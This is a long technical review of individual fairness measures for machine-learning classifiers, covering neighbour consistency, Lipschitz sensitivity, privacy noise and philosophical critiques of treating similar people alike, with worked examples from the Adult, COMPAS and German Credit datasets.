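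On Adult, iFlipper raised consistency from 0.917 to 0.955, which nearly halves the average difference between similar people, while accuracy fell only from 85.5% to 85.3%. The researchers also compared iFlipper's accuracy on Adult with that of three methods that recode people's attributes, including those of Zemel and colleagues and Lahoti and colleagues, after tuning all four to about the same consistency.

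| Classifier (consistency) | iFlipper | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (0.94) | 84.4% | 82.6% |
| Random forest (0.90) | 85.1% | 82.7% |
| Neural network (0.90) | 84.8% | 84.4% |

The advantage was less clear on a credit dataset whose test set had only 201 people. On every dataset, stricter limits required more flips and reduced accuracy further.

These results are better evidence of more similar treatment than the audit's improvements are, because the people compared and the distances between them stayed the same. Whether the flipped labels are fairer depends on what the original labels record. Zhang and colleagues treat disagreement between similar people as a sign of biased labelling. That is reasonable if the labels are a loan officer's past decisions, since the officer may have treated similar applicants differently. It is less reasonable if the labels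 record who repaid, because one of two similar borrowers may have repaid while the other defaulted. Flipping a label then makes a true record false, which was Sweeney's objection to perturbation.

The results also can't be used to predict the effect of privacy noise. If a group of similar borrowers all repaid, iFlipper would leave their labels unchanged. Randomised response that keeps each true label with probability 3/4 would give any two of them matching labels only 62.5% of the time. The noise therefore adds the kind of disagreement that iFlipper removes, though a classifier trained on the noisy labels may smooth much of it out.

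### Privacy noise and group fairness

Arcolezi and colleagues write that differential privacy produces a smoothing effect like the one they found, citing Dwork and colleagues. But Dwork and colleagues only draw a mathematical analogy, and do not measure whether a classifier trained with privacy noise treats similar people more alike. Later experiments on privacy noise mostly measure gaps between groups.

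Much of the work on local differential privacy randomises a protected attribute, such as gender, before training. Suppose half of past applicants were men and half were women, and that 60% of the men and 40% of the women got loans. If each person's recorded gender is correct with probability 3/4, about a quarter of the people in each recorded group belong to the other one. The loan rates for recorded men and women are then about 55% and 45%, so the gap in the data falls from 20 points to 10, and gender becomes less useful to a classifier for predicting who got a loan.

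In *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025) look for the randomisation that reduces this gap the most while meeting a given privacy level and keeping the data useful. They prove that a smaller gap in the data leads to a smaller gap in decisions for classifiers that make the best possible trade-off between accuracy and group disparity. They also report earlier findings that stronger privacy reduced disparity, and that randomising several sensitive attributes helped more than randomising one. One of these earlier studies, *On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness* (2023), tested models trained on original and randomised data on the same original records, which avoids the main ambiguity in the anonymisation audit.

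Makhlouf and colleagues derive limits on how much local privacy can change group disparity, and identify some data distributions where it reduces discrimination and others where it increases it.

A classifier that relies less on gender should give more similar scores to a man and a woman with otherwise identical records. If the similarity metric ignores gender, this would improve all the measures based on scores. However, the classifier may compensate by relying more on attributes associated with gender, such as occupation, which could move the scores of other similar pairs apart. Measuring neighbour consistency before and after the randomisation would show which effect is larger.

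For neural networks, private training usually adds random noise during training instead of to the data. It limits how much each person's record can influence a training step, then adds noise to the combined result. Many studies have found that this reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues tested it on six datasets in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) and found that the effect depended on the dataset and the measure. On the Adult dataset, private training widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Tuning the training settings specifically for private models sometimes gave a better trade-off between performance and fairness, but didn't reliably remove the disparity.

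*FAIRPLAI* (2025), which proposes a way for people to choose between privacy, fairness and accuracy, reports similar variation. On COMPAS, the statistical parity difference fell from 0.24 at low ε to 0.07 at ε = 10, where privacy is weakest. On Adult, it stayed between 0.16 and 0.22 across the whole range of ε.

*Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (2022) also uses a Lipschitz constant, but to limit how much one person's score can change when the model changes, whereas Lipschitz sensitivity compares two people under one model. A person's hard label stays the same if their margin is larger than this constant times the distance between the private and non-private models. The paper uses this result to bound how much group fairness can change. The result also matters for individual fairness, because exact-match consistency on the same test records doesn't change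 if nobody's hard label changes.

### Arbitrary decisions and noise at prediction time

*Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023) comes closest to measuring individual treatment. Differentially private training is random, so repeating it on the same data produces different models, which give some people different decisions. The study found that private training increases this arbitrariness, that it varies a lot between individuals, and that some demographic groups can face more of it than others.

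This is a real problem for the people affected, but it involves one person's decisions across several models, while individual fairness measures compare several people's decisions under one model. Suppose half of the models accepted both Anna and Ben and the other half refused them both. Anna and Ben would get the same decision from each model, so exact-match consistency would be perfect, but the decisions would still be arbitrary.

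A lender can guarantee individual fairness by adding noise when it makes a prediction. *Individual Fairness Revisited* (2020) proves this for a family of metrics d that includes scaled Euclidean distance. The lender shifts an applicant's record by a random amount t and gives the noisy record to the classifier. The probability density of t is proportional to exp(−2d(0, t)), so larger shifts are less likely. The applicant's chance of a loan is the probability that the classifier approves the noisy record.

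For two people at distance d, the densities at any noisy record differ by a factor of at most e^(2d), so their chances of a loan differ by at most d, whatever classifier the lender uses. Anna's and Ben's chances could differ by at most about 0.041.

This guarantee requires a lot of noise. For a single attribute scaled from 0 to 1, the average shift is 0.5, or 25 years if ages span 50 years. With shifts that large, the decision depends only loosely on the applicant's true age. Adding noise to the training data does not provide this guarantee.

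### Private synthetic data

An organisation can measure some statistics of its data with added noise and generate artificial records that match them, instead of releasing noisy records. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) tests classifiers trained on such artificial records. The experiments used Adult, COMPAS, a Utah sample of ACSIncome and an artificial dataset with known biases, at 12 privacy levels from ε = 0.05 to ε = 20. Each experiment was repeated with 20 random seeds, and the classifiers were always tested on real records that had not been used to generate the artificial ones.

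Private synthetic data could reduce both accuracy and group fairness. Methods for correcting unfairness recovered part of the loss, and those that adjust a finished classifier's decisions tended to give the best trade-offs. One of these changes decisions near the threshold to help a disadvantaged group. Another changes decisions at random, with probabilities that depend on the person's group. Both can narrow the gap between groups while giving nearly identical people different decisions, and the random changes can do this even to people with identical records. Angelozzi and Arcolezi measured only differences between groups in accuracy, equal opportunity and statistical parity, so their results don't show how often this happened.

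They also tested the recoding method of Zemel and colleagues, who introduced neighbour consistency for it. The method often brought group differences close to zero but substantially reduced accuracy. On COMPAS, it sometimes recoded the data so that only one outcome remained, so no classifier could be trained. Neighbour consistency would be a natural way to check whether the method still treats similar people alike when it learns from synthetic data.

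None of these studies of local privacy, private training or private synthetic data reports Lipschitz sensitivity, neighbour consistency or exact-match consistency, so they do not show whether privacy noise makes classifiers treat similar people more alike. Angelozzi and Arcolezi already have most of what a first test would need, since they publish their code, keep the real test records unchanged, and use AIF360, which includes a consistency function.

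## Experiments that score the same models with several measures

Researchers can compare the measures more directly by training several models on the same unaltered records and applying every measure to each model. Because the people and the distances between them stay the same, only the predictions can change the results. Zhao and Ng did this on the Adult and COMPAS datasets with a neural network trained to give neighbours similar scores.

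Their method starts from each person's residual, the difference between that person's score and the average score of comparable people. They add the mean squared residual, multiplied by a strength λ, to the network's training loss. At λ = 0 there is no penalty, and at λ = 500, the highest value they tried, large residuals add heavily to the loss.

Zhao and Ng treat two people as comparable if they are within distance 5 of each other. Before measuring distance, they standardise the features and remove the directions in which the averages of protected groups differ. This keeps two people from being far apart merely because one has features typical of men and the other features typical of women. The average is meant to give closer people more weight, but at the chosen settings someone at distance 5 still has 97.5% of the weight of someone with an identical record.

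The network was trained to reduce the residual, so the residual was likely to fall. Two measures that were not used in training are more informative. One is the average score difference between comparable pairs, in which opposite gaps cannot cancel. The other is neighbour consistency on hard labels, with five neighbours.

| Measure | Adult, λ = 0 | Adult, λ = 500 | COMPAS, λ = 0 | COMPAS, λ = 500 |
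|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average residual | 0.0748 | 0.0139 | 0.1002 | 0.0002 |
| Average difference between comparable pairs | 0.262 | 0.197 | 0.280 | 0.089 |
| Hard-label consistency | 0.8929 | 0.9473 | 0.8797 | 0.9904 |
| AUC | 0.877 | 0.874 | 0.674 | 0.618 |

All three fairness measures improved on both datasets. On Adult, predictive performance fell only slightly. On COMPAS, where the network predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, AUC fell from 0.674 to 0.618. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the network lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. A network can reach a consistency of 0.99 by giving nearly everyone the same label, and the share of defendants given each label would show whether that happened here.

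With a weak penalty, one measure sometimes improved while another worsened. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 on COMPAS reduced the average residual from 0.1002 to 0.0984, but hard-label consistency fell from 0.880 to 0.874. The fall in consistency reflects a change in about 45 of 7,200 person-neighbour pairs in a single split of the data, so it may be due to chance.

### How much cancellation could explain

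On Adult, the average residual fell by 81%, but the average difference between comparable pairs fell by only 25%. Zhao and Ng correctly conclude that cancellation alone cannot explain the improvement, since the pairwise measure also improved, but most of the difference between comparable pairs remained.

Cancellation also has a limit. Write rᵢ for person i's residual, and suppose that everyone has the same number of equally weighted neighbours and that being neighbours is mutual. Then, averaging over neighbouring pairs on the left and over people on the right,

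mean of (fᵢ − fⱼ)² = 2 × mean of (fᵢ − ½)rᵢ ≤ mean of |rᵢ|.

Expanding the square gives the equality, because the residuals add up to zero. The inequality holds because every score is within ½ of ½. So if the residuals are tiny, neighbours' scores must be close together.

The COMPAS results at λ = 500 don't fit this limit. The root mean square difference between comparable pairs was 0.116, so the mean square was 0.0135, about 59 times the average residual. People with more neighbours count for more in the pairwise average, which loosens the limit, but the numbers of neighbours would have to be extremely uneven to explain a factor of 59. Zhao and Ng also give two average residuals, 0.0023 and 0.0065, for what appears to be the same COMPAS model, with the same λ and AUC. They may have calculated the residual in more than one way. The measures' agreement on direction is therefore more reliable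 than the size of the fall in the residual.

### Comparison with other fairness methods

Zhao and Ng also compared their penalty with other methods on Adult. The table gives the share of people whose residual exceeded a tolerance and the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy among high earners and the accuracy among everyone else. SenSeI is Yurochkin and Sun's method, and SenSR is an earlier method of the same kind. The pairwise penalty penalizes the network for each score difference between comparable people. Zhao and Ng tested two versions of their own penalty, one that averages the neighbours' probabilities and one that averages their log-odds. For neighbours with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99, the first version gives 0.745 and the second gives about 0.91.

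| Method | Balanced accuracy | Residual above 0.005 | Residual above 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenSR | 76.7% | 50.0% | 67.4% |
| SenSeI | 71.0% | 19.4% | 48.1% |
| iFlipper, strength 0.9 | 75.6% | 56.4% | 66.6% |
| iFlipper, strength 0.5 | 75.8% | 55.6% | 66.4% |
| iFlipper, strength 0.1 | 74.8% | 54.7% | 65.2% |
| Pairwise penalty | 73.5% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Residual penalty, probabilities | 73.7% | 18.1% | 32.6% |
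| Residual penalty, log-odds | 73.5% | 17.7% | 32.0% |

Zhao and Ng chose the strength of the last three methods so that about as many people exceeded the 0.005 tolerance as under SenSeI. At those strengths, their penalty scored about 2.5 points higher in balanced accuracy than SenSeI. Its advantage over the pairwise penalty was at most 0.2 points, too small to mean much in one split of the data. The table has no row for an unpenalised network, so it doesn't show how much any method improved on ordinary training.

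iFlipper does badly in this table, although its developers found that it substantially improved average consistency on Adult. The two results are compatible. Reducing someone's residual from 0.20 to 0.01 makes a large difference to an average, but that person still exceeds a tolerance of 0.005. The comparison also favours methods that directly penalise score differences, since iFlipper only changes training labels.

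### What an average over people hides

Neighbour consistency averages first over each person's neighbours and then over people. With hard labels, the first average hides nothing important, because it is the share of neighbours with the same label as that person. The second average can hide a few people whose labels differ from those of nearly all their neighbours.

Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu address this in *Beyond Consistency* (2025). They keep each person's share of matching neighbours, cᵢ, and summarise these values with two scores that use a threshold δ:

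Proportional Consistency Score (PCS) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[cᵢ ≥ δ]

Balanced Conditioned Consistency (BCC) = (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ · 1[cᵢ ≥ δ]

The PCS is the share of people who reach the threshold. The BCC adds up the consistency of only those people but divides by the total number of people, so each person below the threshold counts as 0. Suppose three banks each have ten applicants, with five neighbours per applicant and δ = 0.5.

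| Bank | Applicants' consistency values | Mean | PCS | BCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten at 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| B | seven at 1, two at 0.4, one at 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | ten at 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The mean doesn't distinguish A from B, although three of B's applicants are classified differently from most of their neighbours. The PCS distinguishes A from B but not from C, and the BCC distinguishes all three.

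Zhao and Ng calculated both scores, which can be combined with the mean to find the average consistency of the people below the threshold. This is the mean minus the BCC, divided by those people's share of the population. On Adult without a penalty, the mean was 0.893, the PCS 0.914 and the BCC 0.871. About 800 of the 9,290 people in the test set therefore disagreed with most of their neighbours, and on average they matched only 25% of them. At λ = 500, the penalty had roughly halved this group to about 410 people, but they matched only 21% of their neighbours on average.

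The choice of δ needs care because a person's share of matching neighbours can exactly equal δ when the number of neighbours is even. At δ = 0.5, a person with five neighbours must match at least three of them (60%), while a person with ten needs to match only five (50%). When Zhao and Ng increased the number of neighbours from five to ten on Adult without a penalty, the mean fell from 0.893 to 0.876, but the PCS rose from 0.914 to 0.921.

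### Agreement about particular people

The measures mostly agreed on which model was more consistent, but agreed much less on which people it treated inconsistently. Zhao and Ng ranked everyone in the test set by residual and again by the share of neighbours with a different label, then calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across all penalties and neighbour counts, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.36 on Adult and from −0.09 to 0.22 on COMPAS. An auditor could use either measure to choose between the networks at λ = 0 and λ = 500, but would often flag different people depending on the measure used.

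Ties explain some of this. With five neighbours, anyone with at least one mismatch has a mismatch share of at least 0.2. The average share on COMPAS at λ = 500 was below 0.01, so at least 95% of people must have tied at zero, and a ranking with that many ties can hardly correlate with any other. Without a penalty, the same reasoning guarantees ties for only about 40% of people, but the correlation was still −0.04.

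Zhao and Ng attribute the disagreement to the difference between scores and hard labels. People with the same label can have very different scores. In their example from Adult, a person with a score of 0.9999 has the same label as all five nearest neighbours, but a larger residual than 99.7% of the test set.

They attribute the opposite kind of disagreement to scores that lie close together on either side of the threshold. Their examples don't fit this explanation. One person in Adult has a score of 0.038 and one of the smallest residuals in the test set, yet all five nearest neighbours have the opposite label. If the threshold is 0.5, each of those neighbours scores at least 0.46 higher. In the COMPAS example, the person scores 0.284 and three of the five neighbours have the opposite label, which means they score at least 0.21 higher.

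A likelier reason is that the two measures compare people with different neighbours. Between 5% and 10% of the pairs in Adult's training data are within distance 5 and so comparable. If the test set is similar, the average person in it has between 460 and 930 comparable people, while the hard-label measure uses only the five nearest neighbours. A person's score can be close to the average score of several hundred people but far from the scores of the nearest five. If this is the reason, the correlation should rise when the hard-label measure uses more neighbours. On Adult without a penalty, it rose from 0.26 with five neighbours to 0.31 with fifteen, but on COMPAS it didn't rise.

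A person in Adult may also have nobody else within distance 5. Zhao and Ng include each person in that person's own average, so anyone in this position has a residual of exactly zero. This applies to 1.5% of the Adult test set, or about 140 people. Zhao and Ng warn that such a zero is not evidence of fairness, but they still count these people as having no violation in their main violation rates.

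This matters most when someone wants to challenge a decision. *What’s Individual About Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to compare imperfectly fair classifiers while keeping the evidence of harm to each individual, partly so that people can seek a remedy. A rejected applicant could use such evidence, but the case might depend on whether the auditor compared the applicant with five neighbours or with everyone within a fixed distance.

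### Normalized Fairness Gain

An ordinary model can also achieve a high score. Djiberou Mahamadou, Goetz and Altman (2024), in *Individual Fairness Through Reweighting and Tuning*, compared plain logistic regression with two versions that penalise score differences between similar people. One version applies the penalty to the training and test records together. The other applies it to the training records first, then adjusts the model on the test records. They used the German Credit dataset, which contains 1,000 loan applicants.

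Their main fairness measure was "prediction consistency", the share of predictions that stay the same when the researchers change a person's recorded sex, age group or both. Despite its name, it doesn't involve neighbours.

| Attribute changed | Plain logistic regression | Joint penalty | Separate penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.940 | 0.958 | 0.963 |
| Age group | 0.920 | 0.943 | 0.937 |
| Both | 0.880 | 0.915 | 0.891 |

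The difference from plain logistic regression was not statistically significant in three of the six comparisons. This is only weak evidence that the methods are equivalent, because the tests used just five rounds of cross-validation and all six averages favoured the penalised models. Plain logistic regression scored between 0.88 and 0.94 without any fairness method, so a score in that range doesn't show that a method has worked.

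Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues therefore propose the Normalized Fairness Gain. For pairs of similar people whose true outcomes differ, the gain is the share that receive the same predicted label with the penalty minus the share that do without it. If 40 of 100 such pairs get matching labels with the penalty and 30 do without it, the gain is 0.1. On German Credit, the shares with the penalty were 0.312 and 0.303, but the gains were only 0.027 and 0.019.

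Subtracting a baseline is a good idea, but this measure has serious problems. If two people's true outcomes differ and their predicted labels match, one of the predictions must be wrong, so errors improve the score. A perfectly accurate classifier would have a share of 0, and one that refused everyone would have a share of 1. Scoring errors this way could make sense if the recorded outcomes were themselves biased. The score also does not improve when a classifier stops treating two similar people with the same true outcome differently, although such treatment is more clearly unfair.

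In this experiment, the researchers set the similarity cut-off so that every pair of people qualified as similar, so the measure didn't test whether similar people were treated alike. A model will then tend to score better if it gives one label more often. The penalised models gave the negative label more often than plain logistic regression, missing about 75% of positive cases compared with 52%, and producing fewer false positives.

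The published shares don't follow the published formula either. The error rates imply that about 74% and 72% of pairs with different outcomes received matching labels. The reported 0.312 and 0.303 fit those rates only if the researchers divided by all pairs, about 42% of which have different outcomes. Using the formula as written would raise the gains to about 0.06 and 0.045. The baseline affects the gains even more. The researchers used their own model with the penalty switched off, which already gave matching labels more often than the plain logistic regression in the table. Measured against plain logistic regression, the gains would be above 0.2, so the finding that the penalties achieved little depends on the choice of unpenalised model.

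### The case for keeping neighbour consistency

Waller and colleagues also object that neighbour consistency depends on the similarity metric. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues keep the measure because it is simple, and limit this problem by using the same metric for every model they compare. They stress that users should understand the measure's pitfalls.

Their experiments score each model with both neighbour consistency and the 99th percentile of the Lipschitz ratios. They tested five methods that blend each person's features with those of connected people or groups before making a prediction. Averaged over German Credit, COMPAS and Adult, all five had better neighbour consistency than logistic regression. The best method, which connects each person to their nearest neighbours, reduced the average gap by 4.5 percentage points. The Lipschitz figure hardly changed, with differences between −0.006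 and +0.002, and was slightly worse for two methods.

The comparison favours consistency because Pérez-Peralta and colleagues selected each model by its accuracy, group fairness and consistency, but not by its Lipschitz figure. In a separate analysis that varied one setting at a time, connecting people to more neighbours improved both measures, but giving more weight to links with group averages improved consistency and worsened the Lipschitz figure. The two measures can therefore conflict on real records even when the distances between people stay the same.

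Neighbour consistency has strong practical advantages. It gives researchers a single number for selecting models, and AIF360 calculates it with one function. It also avoids comparing every pair of people, which can be impractical. Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues, for example, could not compute all pairwise similarities for a dataset of 30,488 people on a laptop with 16 GB of memory.

This is a good reason to calculate each person's consistency, but it doesn't justify publishing only the mean. The PCS, the BCC and a list of the people with the lowest values can all be derived from the same numbers with almost no extra computation. With hard labels, they show how many people receive a different label from most of their neighbours, and who those people are.

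## Whether a better score means fairer treatment

Someone who receives a different decision from similar people may have a complaint, but its strength depends on how similar treatment relates to fairness. Dwork and colleagues make the boldest claim, writing that they "capture fairness" by requiring similar classifications for people who are similar for the task, provided that the metric reflects the truth or society's best approximation to it. They also list discriminatory practices that the condition rules out under a suitable metric. One is redlining, in which a lender avoids certain neighbourhoods to avoid the racial groups who live there. Another is reverse tokenism, in which a firm rejects one strong candidate from the majority group so that it can point to that person when rejected minority candidates complain. This would violate the condition because the rejected candidate would be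 close to people the firm accepted.

### Equal treatment that is still unfair

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives two counterexamples to this claim. In the first, a college admissions system rejects everyone. It treats similar applicants alike, yet capable applicants can rightly complain. In the second, a tool that predicts reoffending satisfies the condition, and then its makers raise everyone's risk score by the same amount for no reason. Sensitivity and consistency measures that compare scores would not change, because adding, say, 0.2 to every score leaves the differences between scores the same.

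If similar treatment is one requirement of fairness among several, it is no objection that a system can meet it by rejecting everyone, because the system can still fail the others. Fleisher largely accepts this position, on which a clear violation is evidence of unfairness, while compliance is evidence of fairness that other findings, such as a large gap between groups, can outweigh. A defender could also reply, less convincingly, that rejecting everyone is wasteful or unjust but not unfair. Fleisher answers that a rejected applicant's complaint of unfairness would be apt, and that a notion of fairness that permits such decisions would do little to make machine learning more ethical.

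Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, also argues that individual and group measures are not fundamentally opposed. The two still need separate checks. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) warns that enforcing individual fairness alone could widen gaps between groups, because the constraint may restrict predictions for some subgroups more than others.

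Fairness may not strictly require similar treatment. Fleisher cites an argument by Johnson and Jordan that a strict requirement would forbid sharp cut-offs such as a minimum driving age, which separates people born a day apart. Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019) show in *Preference-Informed Fairness* that requiring similar outcomes can also leave people with outcomes they like less. If two equally qualified borrowers want different kinds of loan, both are better off getting the kind they prefer than having equal chances of each kind.

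Fleisher also objects that the principle is circular as a definition, because someone must decide which features are fair to treat as relevant before building the metric. Suppose one university's system favours white applicants because racism elsewhere makes them more likely to succeed, while another adds points to Black applicants' test scores to correct for unequal access to test preparation. Each system could satisfy the Lipschitz condition under some metric that takes race into account, so only a moral judgement distinguishes them. The best reply is that building such judgements into a metric means they are applied to everyone, which can reveal violations nobody had noticed. This reply defends the condition as an auditing tool, but not as a definition of fairness.

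Another objection concerns values that have no common scale. An admissions committee cannot decide between two applicants with equal grades and test scores: Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then retakes the test and gains 20 points, but the committee still cannot decide. Fleisher argues that indecision implies equal distance from an ideal applicant, so Claire must be as far from the ideal as Bridget both before and after the retake. But the extra points clearly brought Claire closer to the ideal, so no set of distances can satisfy all these conditions.

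A committee's indecision between two applicants may not mean that they are equally distant from the ideal, since a choice can be hard even if one is slightly closer. A similarity metric also only needs to measure how alike two people are, not who is better. Still, the objection shows that reasonable people could defend quite different distances between a volunteer and a prizewinner. An auditor could use the smallest defensible distance, but this might require nearly equal chances for people whom some would treat differently. Fleisher suggests replacing distances with a partial ranking of similarity, but admits that this would constrain decisions less.

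### Arranging scores to disadvantage a group

Räz (2023) proves in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* that a classifier can satisfy the Lipschitz condition while its scores disadvantage a particular group. The method starts with scores that satisfy the condition and changes them by a rule that never moves two scores further apart, so the new scores satisfy it too.

One such rule is a local contraction, which merges a range of scores into a single value. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, 20 of whom score above 0.5. Another 50 people in group A and 10 in group B score between 0.4 and 0.5, averaging 0.45 in both groups. The rule gives everyone in this range a score of 0.4 and lowers every score above it by 0.1. Group A's average score falls by 0.045 and group B's by 0.025.

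A folding map reverses the order of the scores within a range. If the range is 0.5 to 0.6, someone at 0.6 drops to 0.4, someone at 0.5 stays there, and everyone above the range drops by 0.2. Some stronger applicants then rank below weaker ones. Räz's proofs show that folding a range creates a gap between groups twice as large as contracting the same range to its lowest score does.

If testers use scores, neither rule can worsen sensitivity, pairwise consistency or exact-match consistency. Neighbour consistency can get worse, because gaps in opposite directions may no longer cancel out. For example, if a person scores 0.5 and their neighbours score 0.4 and 0.6, the gap between the person's score and the neighbours' average is zero before the fold and 0.1 after it.

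These manipulations work only if the groups' scores have different distributions, and they also harm members of other groups who score in or above the chosen range. Räz suggests that contractions could arise innocently, for example when an organisation sorts scores into risk bins. But ordinary binning doesn't lower every score above the bin. If everyone from 0.4 to 0.5 gets 0.4 and nobody else's score changes, two people who scored 0.50 and 0.51 end up 0.11 apart, which may violate the condition.

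The natural defence is to add other requirements. Räz recommends combining individual and group measures, and preserving the order of scores where order matters. Checking the order would detect a fold but not a contraction, whereas statistical parity can detect both.

*Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva, 2024) discusses an opposite condition, under which two people's predictions must differ by at least as much as the people do. This would rule out rejecting everyone and could rule out many contractions. But combined with the original condition, it would require the difference between any two people's scores to equal the distance between those people. Three people who are all equally far apart could not satisfy this, because three scores on a line cannot all be equally far apart.

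Eva would replace individual comparisons with a group condition: the difference between two groups' average scores should not exceed the difference between their actual outcome rates. If 70% of men and 65% of women repay, the average scores could differ by at most 0.05. Eva argues that equally accurate models can rely on different attributes and so imply different similarity metrics, with no principled way to choose between them. Using actual rates avoids that choice. However, if a bank swaps the scores of a strong and a weak applicant from the same group, the group's average doesn't change. Eva acknowledges this and replies that error rates would reveal the problem if the bank swapped many people's scores. A single swap could still go unnoticed, which is a good reason to keep individual measures even though they depend on a metric.

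### When generalisation decides who is similar

Räz also shows how much the condition depends on the detail in the records. If every person has a unique record, and the metric puts any two different records at distance 1, every classifier satisfies the condition. If the metric puts everyone at distance 0, only a classifier that gives everyone the same prediction satisfies it. Generalisation makes the records coarser, which moves the data towards the second case. People in the same band then automatically get the same prediction, so their matching predictions don't show whether they should have been treated alike.

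Sometimes the discarded difference was irrelevant. Fleisher describes two college applicants from the same high school with similar grades and test scores, one from a less wealthy family. A classifier trained on past admissions scores the wealthier applicant at 0.9 and the other at 0.7. If wealth should not affect admission, the metric might put them only 0.01 apart, so a gap of 0.2 between their scores is far too large. Suppose the data holder merges all family incomes into one category, nothing else in the records reveals income, and the retrained classifier gives both applicants 0.8. Testers can confirm that this is a real improvement by checking the original records, where the applicants are still 0.01 apart but now receive the same score.

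In other cases the difference mattered. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) gives the example of a year away from school, which means something different if the student was ill than if they were suspended. Suppose that, among students with the same grades, a classifier gives 0.8 to those with no absence, 0.8 to those who took medical leave and 0.4 to those who were suspended. If the data holder merges the two kinds of absence, the retrained classifier might give every absent student 0.6. The absent students' scores then agree perfectly, but a student who was ill scores 0.2 less than an otherwise identical classmate with no absence.

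On the original records, a metric could put that student at distance 0 from the classmate, because illness is no reason to treat them differently. Generalisation removes the information needed to recognise the unfairness, because a metric on the generalised records could put the two at distance 0 only by also putting suspended students at distance 0 from students with no absence.

Arcolezi and colleagues warn that the gains in their audit may not reflect "genuine improvements in equitable treatment", because they come mainly from making people's attributes more alike. They recommend auditing individual cases to avoid "fair washing", or presenting a system as fairer than it is. For example, an organisation could publish the improved agreement between neighbours but leave out the wider gap between men and women.

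The advice to use moderate privacy settings, such as k = 10, doesn't solve this problem. On the Adult dataset, the similarity-weighted difference was already almost zero at that setting. A more useful audit would take pairs of people whom generalisation merged, look up their original records, and ask someone who understands the task whether the lost difference mattered.

### Obtaining a metric independently

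To repeat that judgement across a whole dataset, auditors need a metric that doesn't come from the altered records. Ilvento proposes building one from the answers of a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the task well. Exact distances are difficult to obtain this way, so the arbiter mostly answers questions such as "Is Anna more similar to Ben or to Chloe?"

The method compares everyone with a representative person. Suppose the representative is Chloe, and the arbiter's distances match those in the bank example. Anna is 0.372 from Chloe and Ben is 0.333, so by the triangle inequality Anna and Ben must be at least 0.039 apart. Otherwise, going from Anna to Chloe through Ben would be shorter than going directly. The true distance is 0.041, which is close to this estimate.

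The minimum distance isn't always so close to the true one, because two people equally far from Chloe could be identical or very different. Ilvento therefore uses several representatives and takes the largest of the minimum distances they give. Comparison questions are enough to sort people by their distance from each representative, and the arbiter then gives exact distances for only a few of them. Sorting 1,000 people by their distance from one representative takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, far fewer than the almost 500,000 pairs of people.

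Apart from a small rounding error, the method never overestimates a distance. A classifier that satisfies the condition with the estimated distances also satisfies it with the true ones, so the errors lead to false alarms for an auditor rather than missed violations. For example, when Chloe is the only representative, Ben and Dev appear to be 0.0027 apart instead of 0.005, and their sensitivity ratio rises from 6 to about 11.

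Ilvento's results are theoretical and mostly assume that arbiters are consistent and agree with one another, though Ilvento also analyses a version in which they make limited errors and can declare a comparison too close to call. If arbiters strongly disagree, Ilvento recommends discussing the case, since they may have different expertise or society may not have reached a consensus.

Olson and colleagues allow for mistakes by assuming that an expert is more likely to identify the closer person when the difference in distance is larger. If the squared distances are 1 and 2, the expert chooses correctly about 73% of the time. Their algorithm makes a rough estimate of the metric and then adjusts it to fit the answers better. They prove that, under their assumptions, the estimate approaches the true metric as the number of people in the data grows. Their experiments support this, but the answers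 were simulated, so the results don't show that real experts' judgements follow such a metric.

Fleisher's objection about bias applies here because collecting more answers tends to cancel out random mistakes but not shared prejudice. If experts consistently treat applicants from one ethnic group as less similar to successful applicants, the algorithm will learn that prejudice more accurately as it receives more answers.

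Fleisher knew of no work on learned metrics that explicitly considered implicit bias, but Ilvento had already suggested a partial safeguard. An arbiter decides whether a sensitive attribute should affect a judgement. If the arbiter says no, other arbiters judge the same case with that attribute removed or changed, and a different result prompts further review. This could catch a direct reaction to race but could miss a bias that works through a person's address. Fleisher's remedy is to check group measures as well, which would help with biases that show up only across many cases.

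*An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) gathered people's judgements about COMPAS predictions of reoffending and used them to test several algorithms for learning a metric. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) describes an experiment to decide which attributes a metric should include. Crowdworkers see pairs of defendants whom a metric rates as very similar but whose risk scores differ greatly, and judge whether the difference in scores is fair. If they say it is, the metric may give too little weight to a relevant difference between the defendants. The researchers would leave race out if a metric that includes it conflicts with these judgements significantly more often than one without disputed attributes. The test measures what people perceive as fair, so biases they share can also affect the result.

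A similarity metric can also be learned from existing data. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) presents two methods, FACE and EXPLORE. According to Fleisher, their inputs can include human feedback and training examples that people have grouped or constructed as similar. Such a metric is independent of generalisation only if people selected the examples from the original records. It also reflects their judgement about what counts as similar.

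In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) separates the question of which pairs of people deserve similar scores from the question of how large a gap between their scores is acceptable. Lipschitz sensitivity assumes that the acceptable gap doubles when the distance between two people doubles. Shah points out that people can state an acceptable gap for a particular pair without endorsing this assumption.

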